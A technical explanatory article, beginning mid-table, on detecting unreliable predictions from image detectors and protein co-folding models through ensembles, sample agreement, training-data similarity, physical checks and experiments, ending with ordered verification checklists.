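| Unfamiliar objects missed | 80% | 37% | 39% | 19% |
| False alarms, lowest and highest group | 0.05% to 20.1% | 0.8% to 7.5% | 0% to 36.6% | 2.6% to 5.8% |

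Small boxes and boxes at the edge of the image had the highest false-alarm rates under a single threshold. With that threshold, a car's detector would have rejected many real pedestrians who were far away or half out of view.

Lee and colleagues also checked whether detection scores depended on the object or on the collection its photograph came from. They drew boxes around empty background in familiar and unfamiliar images. A score that depends only on objects should have an AUROC of 0.5 on these boxes. PLUM's AUROC was within 0.06 of this in three of four comparisons but 0.735 in the other, so part of its success in that comparison came from differences between the photo collections. SAFE, a rival method that trains a small network on the detector's features, had AUROCs as far as 0.44 from 0.5. Its AUROC also fell by 0.284 when the familiar objects came from the same collection as the unfamiliar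 ones.

PLUM wrongly accepted a zebra that looked like a horse, and it can only check objects that the detector has drawn a box around. The benchmark is also imperfect, since the YOLO study found known objects in images that were supposed to contain none.

### What could warn a user about an unfamiliar protein

Before trusting a predicted structure, a biologist can check how many related sequences the model received as input and how closely the protein resembles proteins in the training data.

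The number of rows in a multiple sequence alignment (MSA) overstates the evidence, because a hundred nearly identical sequences contain little more information than one. The usual correction gives each sequence a weight of 1/mᵢ, where mᵢ is the number of sequences in the alignment that closely resemble it, including itself:

effective depth = Σᵢ 1/mᵢ.

An alignment with 100 near-copies of one sequence and 20 very different sequences has an effective depth of 100 × 1/100 + 20 = 21. AlphaFold 2 becomes much less accurate when the effective depth falls below about 30.

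Alignment depth measures how much evidence the model has, not how unusual the protein is. A deep alignment can strongly support the wrong structure. For example, most relatives of a fold-switching protein may support only one of its folds. Changing 11 residues around the ATP site of CDK2 leaves enough of the sequence intact for a search to return much the same alignment. Sequences created by database errors can also have relatives created by the same errors. Conversely, a model may correctly predict a short helix without an alignment.

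Searching the training structures for similar sequences works better in some of these cases. Only three of the 78 artificial repeats that Pratt and colleagues tested matched anything in the Protein Data Bank, so a user who distrusted predictions without a match would have doubted the other 75, whatever their pLDDT.

The same search is falsely reassuring when the model reproduces a structure from its training data. BCCIPα and uncut interleukin-18 both closely match proteins of known structure, and the AlphaFold models predicted those proteins' structures for them instead of the structures seen in experiments. For a mutated, uncut or fold-switching protein, a close match in the training data is a reason to check whether the model has copied the matching structure.

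One could also compare the predicted structure with the training structures. But this measures how familiar the prediction is, and a prediction copied from the training data will look familiar even when it is wrong.

The similarity score in Runs N' Poses avoids that problem by using the ligand's true position. This is why it tracks accuracy so well, and also why nobody can calculate it for a new complex without first determining the structure. Suppose a ligand really binds in a new pocket that shares 10% of its residues with the closest training example. If its chemical features overlap with the training ligand's by 0.8 and 30% of its volume sticks out, the similarity is 0.1 × (0.4 + 0.35) = 0.075, or about 8 out of 100. Now suppose the model wrongly puts the ligand in a pocket that shares 90% of its residues with a training example. With the other values unchanged, a user who calculates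 the score from this prediction gets 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675, or about 68, so the error makes the complex look familiar.

A user can calculate parts of the score before running the model. The ligand's chemistry is always known, but on Mac1 its similarity to earlier ligands had no meaningful relationship with AlphaFold 3's accuracy. The pocket is more informative. In the PoseX tests, AlphaFold 3's average error was about twice as large for unfamiliar pockets, although that group was small. If mutation experiments or a related drug have already shown where a ligand binds, the user can compare that pocket with the training structures in advance. Otherwise, the user can compare only the predicted pocket, and needs other evidence, such as a second model or an experiment, to tell whether that pocket is right.

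## Comparing repeated predictions and checking them against physics and experiment

A single prediction often gives no sign that it is wrong, but a user can make several and see whether they agree. Suppose someone trains five classifiers on the same photographs of dogs, foxes and cats, starting each from different random weights. Because they share training data, all five tend to give the same label to images similar to those photographs. The data doesn't determine a label for a kettle, so the different starting weights can affect the result, and three classifiers might label it "dog" and two "cat".

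Agreement between networks is weaker evidence that a prediction is right than disagreement is that something is wrong, because networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake. If nearly all the cats in the training set are on sofas, all the networks may label a dog on a sofa as a cat.

### Ensembles and dropout

Researchers call such a group of networks a deep ensemble. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) recommended training five networks on the whole dataset, each with its own random initial weights and order of examples, and averaging their softmax values. An older way to make networks differ is to give each one a random sample of the data, drawn with replacement. This made results worse, probably because each network then trains on only about 63% of the distinct examples.

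Monte Carlo dropout, which Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed, needs only one trained network. Dropout switches off random units at each training step. Developers normally turn it off after training, but here they leave it on and run the same image through the network many times. The runs share one set of weights, so their predictions can vary less than those of separately trained networks. In tests by Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, ensembles matched or clearly beat dropout.

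The usual summary of the averaged probabilities p̄₁ to p̄ₙ is their entropy, measured here in bits:

H(p̄) = −Σᵢ p̄ᵢ log₂ p̄ᵢ.

It is 0 when the average puts everything on one class and 1 when it is split evenly between two. Entropy divides into two parts:

H(p̄) = [H(p̄) − average of H(p)] + average of H(p).

The last term is the uncertainty in each network's own prediction, and the part in square brackets is the disagreement between the networks. The table shows the calculation for two networks that can answer only "dog" or "fox".

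| Photograph | "Dog", network 1 | "Dog", network 2 | Total entropy | Individual doubt | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred animal | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Kettle | 90% | 10% | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Another kettle | 99% | 99% | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

The first two photographs have the same total entropy for different reasons. A sharper photograph might resolve the first case, and more varied training data might resolve the second. Both networks make the same confident error on the third photograph, and neither part of the entropy reveals it.

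Disagreement between networks may add little to the uncertainty a single network already reports. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, tested 13 ensembles of five networks on familiar and unfamiliar images, measuring disagreement by the variance of the probabilities. The networks disagreed more on unfamiliar images, but each one was also less certain about them. Among images with the same level of single-network uncertainty, disagreement was almost the same whether the images were familiar or not. All the unfamiliar images showed familiar classes, either from another collection or with added distortions, so the experiment didn't test whether disagreement helps with classes absent from training, such as kettles.

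Averaging does improve the probabilities. The ensemble's Brier score is lower, and therefore better, than its members' average score by exactly the variance of their probabilities. If the first kettle in the table were really a dog, the two networks would score 0.02 and 1.62, an average of 0.82, while the ensemble would score 0.50. But Abe and colleagues found that a single wider network scored nearly the same as an ensemble of four smaller ones and improved on largely the same images.

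### Agreement among 25 predicted structures

Repeated samples from a co-folding model such as AlphaFold 3 need no extra training, but they all come from one set of weights. Their spread shows how much the model's predictions vary for a given input, but not what a separately trained model would have predicted.

*Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (Broster, Popovic and colleagues, 2026) compared this spread with the models' own confidence scores. The study used predictions from seven co-folding models for complexes in the Runs N' Poses benchmark, with 25 predicted ligand positions, or poses, per complex. A pose counted as correct if it was within 2 Å of the experimental one and reproduced its contacts with the protein well.

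Choosing the pose with the highest ipTM gave a correct answer 60.4% of the time, compared with 58.6% for choosing at random. The gain was small because in about three-quarters of cases the 25 poses were either all correct or all wrong, so the choice could not matter. In the remaining cases, ipTM succeeded 61.4% of the time and random choice 54.3%. ipTM is a weak guide to which pose to pick, but somewhat better than it appears from the overall figures.

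A user also needs to know whether to trust the chosen pose at all. The 25 poses were an average of 0.30 Å apart when all were correct and 3.11 Å apart when all were wrong. Correct poses have to be fairly close together because they are all close to the same experimental position. Wrong poses could be just as close together, but they usually were not.

The researchers turned this into the CORE score. For each of N poses, take the distances δ to its three nearest neighbours among the other poses, and cap each distance at T = 2 Å. Then

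CORE = 1 − (1/3N) Σᵢ Σₘ min(δᵢₘ, T) / T,

where i runs over the poses and m over the three neighbours. Suppose there are five poses, four of them 0.4 Å from one another and the fifth far away. Each distance within the group contributes 0.4/2 = 0.2, and each of the outlier's distances contributes 1. The average is (4 × 0.2 + 1)/5 = 0.36, so the score is 0.64.

The table shows how well several measures separated correct top-ranked poses from wrong ones, averaged over the seven models.

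| Measure | AUROC |
|---|---|
| CORE score | 0.866 |
| Smallest distance between any two poses | 0.850 |
| Average distance between poses | 0.848 |
| Runs N' Poses similarity to the training data | 0.771 |
| ipTM | 0.757 |
| Models' overall confidence | 0.714 |

Most of the improvement comes from measuring agreement between predictions, since a plain average distance does nearly as well as the CORE formula. Agreement also did better than the similarity score in the fourth row, even though that score requires the experimental answer. CORE was most useful for rejecting predictions. In the tenth of cases with the lowest CORE scores, 5.8% of the top-ranked poses were correct, compared with 27.3% in the tenth with the lowest ipTM. In the tenths with the highest scores, 96.1% were correct for CORE and 92.1% for ipTM.

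Predictions can agree completely and still be wrong. When all 25 poses lay within 0.5 Å of one another, 93% were correct. The risk of error may be higher for complexes unlike those in the training data. Among 205 cases with a CORE score in the top quarter and a similarity to the training data in the bottom quarter, 82.4% of the top-ranked poses were correct. A model that put ATP into a ruined binding site the same way every time would also get a high CORE score.

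The formula can also give a high score when the poses disagree. If 12 poses form one tight group and 13 form another, every pose has three close neighbours, so the score is high even though at least one group must be wrong if only one position is correct. The average distance between poses would show the split.

Agreement among a model's samples is informative partly because current models don't fully reproduce the range of positions a ligand can take. Broster and colleagues point out that a real ligand may move among several positions of similar energy. A better model would reproduce that variety, so its samples would spread out even when its predictions were correct.

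### Reading the network's internal steps

Gao, He and colleagues (2025), in *CONFIDE*, look for warning signs inside a co-folding model. They take the last denoising step, in which the data pass through a series of layers, and average the numbers for all parts of the complex after each layer. This gives a path of points h₀ to h_L through the network's feature space. Their score, CODE, measures how much the path winds:

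CODE = (1/L) Σₗ ‖hₗ₊₁ − hₗ‖ / ‖h_L − h₀‖.

Three steps of length 1 in a straight line give a score of (1/3) × 3/3 = 0.33. If the same three steps double back and end 1 unit from the start, the score is (1/3) × 3/1 = 1. CONFIDE is a weighted sum of CODE and the model's usual confidence score, which consists mostly of pLDDT.

On 33 complexes held together by molecular glues, drugs that make two proteins stick together, CONFIDE had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the prediction error, compared with 0.42 for pLDDT. But Gao and colleagues tried every pair of whole-number weights from −10 to 10 and kept the pair with the highest correlation on those same complexes. A user with a new complex has no known errors to fit the weights to, so the correlation would probably be lower on new complexes. The researchers also ran Boltz-1 without multiple sequence alignments, which is not how most people would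 use it.

The gains were much smaller elsewhere. The correlation rose from 0.87 to 0.89 for a related class of drug complexes, from 0.62 to 0.65 on recent PDB structures, and from 0.68 to 0.72 on targets from the CASP15 prediction contest. On rigid proteins, CONFIDE was no better than pLDDT.

Gao and colleagues interpret CODE as a measure of topological frustration, the difficulty a chain has in reaching its fold because its parts are connected and get in one another's way. Their evidence is a rank correlation of −0.82 between CODE and folding rates in what they describe as a sample of 16 proteins. However, the p-values they report fit a sample of 11. With 16 proteins, the p-value for this correlation would be about 0.0001, not the reported 0.002. The paper also has smaller inconsistencies, such as a set of flexible proteins that has 30 members in one place and 29 in another. Even if the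 correlation is real, so few proteins cannot establish what CODE measures.

CODE also rose with the number of clashes, which Gao and colleagues define as atoms less than 1.5 Å apart. The correlation was 0.36, compared with 0.18 for pLDDT. But a user can count clashes from the coordinates without access to the network's layers.

### Physical checks on a predicted structure

Programs that examine only the finished coordinates do not use the predictor's confidence scores. Each program tests for particular faults, and a structure can be wrong without having any of them.

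| Check | Errors it can catch | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| PoseBusters | distorted ligands; ligands that overlap the protein | a well-shaped ligand in the wrong pocket |
| Verify3D | amino acids in unsuitable surroundings | local faults that the average hides; ligand errors |
| Molecular dynamics | strained structures that soon come apart | wrong structures that last as long as the simulation |
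| Packing screen in *Fold or flop* | long bent helices; twisted strands | wrong folds with ordinary packing |
| Crystallography or cryo-EM | wrong folds, domain positions, side chains and ligand positions | shapes the protein takes only under other conditions; parts too mobile to see |

PoseBusters checks whether a ligand has realistic bond lengths and angles, whether rings that should be flat are flat, and whether the ligand collides with the protein. In 6.2% of the cases that Broster and colleagues examined, none of the 25 poses passed. A correctly placed ligand can fail too, since no pose passed in about 5% of the cases where all 25 were in the right position. A short energy calculation can often repair such faults. In the ruined ATP pockets, PoseBusters could catch predictions with overlapping atoms, but it could miss a ligand in an emptied pocket, which has plenty of room for the ligand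 but little left to hold it.

Verify3D flagged most of the β-solenoids that AlphaFold 2 predicted for random repeats, but it passed some with obvious local faults.

Molecular dynamics tests whether a structure is stable, but only over a short simulated time. Among the proteins whose folding rates Gao and colleagues list, the fastest, HP36, folds in about 10 microseconds, and the slowest, AcP, takes about 100 seconds. A one-microsecond simulation covers a tenth of the first time and a hundred-millionth of the second. An unstable structure may lose its shape much faster than a protein folds, but remaining stable for a microsecond is weak evidence that a structure is correct. The calculated forces are also approximate.

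### Screening whole proteomes

Simulations are too slow to check the whole AlphaFold database. *Fold or flop* describes a screen that needs much less computation. For each residue, it counts the other residues within 10 Å, then places the whole protein on a map according to the 25th and 75th percentiles of those counts. Compact, well-folded proteins cluster in one area. Many predicted human proteins fall in another area with looser packing. Only 32 of 73,169 human structures in the PDB fall in the most crowded part of that second area, and all 32 are very small, partly unfolded proteins.

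Standard quality checks did not pick out the implausible structures in that area. PROCHECK and PhiSiCal-Checkup, which detect unusual angles, mainly flagged disordered regions. A long bent helix has ordinary angles at every residue, so neither tool flagged it. VoroMQA, which measures packing, gave poor scores to both disordered and misfolded regions.

The screen also scores each residue by comparing its surroundings with the 100 most similar examples in a set of 100,000 residues labelled plausible or implausible. In 3,711 of 23,393 predicted human structures (15.8%), at least a tenth of the residues had a pLDDT of 70 or more but a poor score, and in 480 structures at least half of the residues did.

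These are counts of suspicious predictions, and nobody has measured how many are wrong. Cazals and Sarti considered their labels too unreliable for an accuracy test, so they reported disagreement with pLDDT instead. Most disagreements involve long bent helices. The score was trained to reject these partly on examples that a geometric rule selected from the same predictions for human proteins, so finding many of them does not confirm that they are errors. The screen is best used to choose structures for closer inspection.

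### Experimental confirmation

Crystallographers map a protein's electrons from how its crystals scatter X-rays. In cryo-electron microscopy (cryo-EM), researchers freeze many copies of a molecule, photograph them with an electron microscope and combine the images into a three-dimensional map. A biologist can place the predicted atoms in either kind of map and see where they do not fit. Crystallographers often use a prediction to help calculate the map, which can bias the map towards the prediction, so a fair test should calculate the map without the part being tested. A blurry cryo-EM map may confirm where the domains are without showing the side chains.

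These maps can reveal errors that all the other checks miss, including a physically reasonable structure with the wrong fold. But they show the protein only under particular conditions. A crystal of a fold-switching protein may show only one of its folds, and a disordered tail is usually not clearly visible in either kind of map.

Simpler experiments can answer narrower questions. Circular dichroism, which measures how a protein absorbs polarised light, gives a rough estimate of how much of the chain forms helices or strands. For one artificial repeat, three predictors gave a solenoid, a long helix and a disordered chain. Circular dichroism could help decide between them, but someone would first have to make the protein.

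Binding assays test whether a ligand binds at all, which a predicted pose cannot show. Some co-folding models, such as Boltz-2, also estimate how strongly a ligand binds, but an assay measures it. In BTK, an enzyme targeted by blood cancer drugs, the A428D mutation puts a larger, charged side chain at the entrance to the drug's pocket. A laboratory test detected no binding of the drug fenebrutinib to this mutant, yet when Gao and colleagues ran the mutant through Boltz-1, the model placed the drug in the pocket with no obvious obstruction. The tests on CDK2's ATP pocket relied on simulations to show that the ligand should leave, but here an experiment supports the same criticism, although for only one mutation. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.83 between CONFIDE and measured binding strength for this drug, but from only six versions of the protein.

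### Checking an object detector with a second model

For images, a second model can serve a similar purpose to a physical check if it was trained on much broader data. *SAM3-O2D2* (Görnhardt, Bartels and Fingscheidt, 2026) uses SAM3, a large model that finds whatever object a user names. If a detector labels something a cow, the method prompts SAM3 to find cows in the same image. It accepts the label if SAM3 draws a box with enough confidence and the area the two boxes share is at least 20% of the total area they cover. In one example, the detector labeled an elephant a cow, and SAM3 found no cow there.

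The table gives results for detectors trained on everyday photographs or road scenes. The last column shows the share of unknown objects that the method wrongly accepted when its threshold was set to accept 95% of known ones.

| Detector | Unknown objects from | AUROC | Unknown objects accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | MS-COCO | 0.975 | 6.6% |
| Everyday | OpenImages | 0.946 | 16.5% |
| Road | MS-COCO | 0.985 | 4.6% |
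| Road | OpenImages | 0.984 | 5.0% |
| Everyday, with known and unknown objects in the same images | MS-COCO | 0.941 | 16.2% |

The last row is closest to normal use, where a street may contain both a dog and a fox. Some of the errors on OpenImages are faults in the test. For example, an image that was supposed to contain no known objects contained a real bottle. In the first row's test, the method accepted 21.7% of small unknown objects and 3.7% of large ones.

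In the same test, it rejected 5% of the boxes on familiar images, but nearly all of these false alarms were useful because they caught errors by the detector, such as a wrong class or a box around nothing. Only 0.27% of the boxes were real, correctly labelled objects that SAM3 failed to confirm.

SAM3-O2D2 can check only the boxes that a detector has drawn. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) tried to predict when a detector has missed a person. They trained a small network to compare the internal features of the detector YOLOv8 with those of DINO, a general image model. The network turns each set of features into a vector of 64 numbers. If the two vectors point in different directions, the system rejects the image as unsafe.

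The researchers set the threshold so that the system would reject 5% of the images in which YOLOv8 had found everyone. On ordinary photographs, YOLOv8 found 64.3% of the people across all images and 84.5% of those in the images the system accepted. The system identifies images that need another look but does not find the missing people, and YOLOv8 still missed 15.5% of the people in the accepted images.

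The benefit was much smaller on cartoons, sketches, paintings, handmade objects, tattoos and bad-weather scenes. The average share of people found across these six categories rose only from 29.1% to 34.2%. In bad weather, which matters most for a car, it rose from 66.1% to 71.4%. The paper's conclusion states that the system reaches 85% on both ordinary and new kinds of image, but its results contradict this.

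A network can produce closely matching lists of 64 numbers for an image in which the detector has missed most of the people. Zimmermann and colleagues had expected unfamiliar images to trigger a warning automatically because two random lists of this length almost never point in nearly the same direction, but a network's response to a sketch is not random.

### Do models fail together?

Two checks are much less reliable together than they seem if they make the same mistakes. For example, two classifiers that are each wrong on 10% of images would both be wrong on 1% if their errors were independent, but on 5% if they shared half their errors.

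Researchers measure this overlap with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C),

where A is the share of images on which both models are right or both are wrong, and C is the share expected by chance. In the example, C is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. With half the errors shared, A is 0.90, so κ is 0.08/0.18 = 0.44. Independent errors give 0 and identical ones give 1.

Models trained on the same data tend to fail on the same inputs, as *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) found in tests with images, text and tables of numbers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) looked at questions that both language models in a pair got wrong, and found that the two were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they were more accurate, came from the same developer or had the same basic design. Those results may not carry over to image classifiers or protein predictors,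 but they are a reason not to assume that two highly accurate models make independent errors.

Running the same model again is an even weaker check. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) asked models that answer questions about images to follow tangled paths and report a sequence of eight colours. When two runs of the same model were both wrong, they gave the same wrong sequence 42% to 74% of the time, depending on the model, which is too often to be chance given how many sequences are possible.

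The same happens with the checks described above. One detector labelled a pineapple a potted plant, and SAM3 confirmed the label. The co-folding models were all trained on the PDB, and all four that Masters and colleagues tested still placed ATP in a pocket stripped of its side chains. In the Runs N' Poses data, four of six models found no correct pose for the complex 7UY4, even though it closely resembles their training data. The scatter among one model's poses was a warning sign of this failure.

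People and image models make rather different mistakes. *LAION-C* (2025) reports a kappa of 0.15 to 0.45 between human and model errors, so a human reviewer can catch many errors that a second network would repeat. For proteins, a physics calculation or an experiment is a more independent check than another model trained on the PDB.

### An order of checks for one protein structure

It makes sense to start with the quickest checks and stop if one rules out the structure. The times are approximate and depend on the size of the protein.

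1. Read the pLDDT for the region of interest, the PAE between its domains and the ipTM for any interface. These scores come with the prediction and cost nothing extra.
2. Run a geometry check, and PoseBusters if there is a ligand. This takes seconds to minutes on an ordinary computer.
3. Search the PDB for similar sequences, and consider whether the protein has a mutation, a missing partner or a known second fold. This takes a biologist minutes to hours, and it can reveal that the model may have copied a familiar structure.
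4. Draw 25 samples and measure how far apart they are, then try a model with a different design. This usually takes minutes to hours on a graphics processor. Widely scattered poses are a good reason to reject a ligand position, while close agreement is a reason to continue.
5. Simulate the structure if its stability is in doubt. Setting up and running a useful simulation can take days.
6. Test the prediction in the laboratory. A binding assay may take days once the protein is available, but making the protein can take weeks, and a full experimental structure can take months or years.

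Someone choosing which residues to mutate next could reasonably stop after the fourth step, because the mutation experiment will also test the predicted structure. A company about to spend a year developing a drug around a predicted binding site should get an experimental structure first.

### An order of checks for one image

An image usually needs an answer much sooner, and some of the checks require preparation before the image arrives.

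1. Look at the classifier's confidence and an out-of-distribution score, such as the Mahalanobis distance. Both add almost no time.
2. Ask a broader model to confirm the label. SAM3-O2D2 took an average of 0.1 seconds per image on a data-centre graphics processor, not counting the original detector.
3. Compare several networks if an ensemble is available. Five networks take five times the computation and five training runs. Dropout avoids the extra training but still needs repeated runs. A developer starting from scratch might do as well with one larger network.
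4. Show the image to a person, ideally before revealing the label, so that the label does not influence what the person sees. This takes seconds of attention, but someone has to be available.
5. Get new evidence, such as another frame, a second camera angle or a report from someone nearby. This may take seconds or minutes, and it can settle a case in which the original image is too unclear for either a network or a person to judge.
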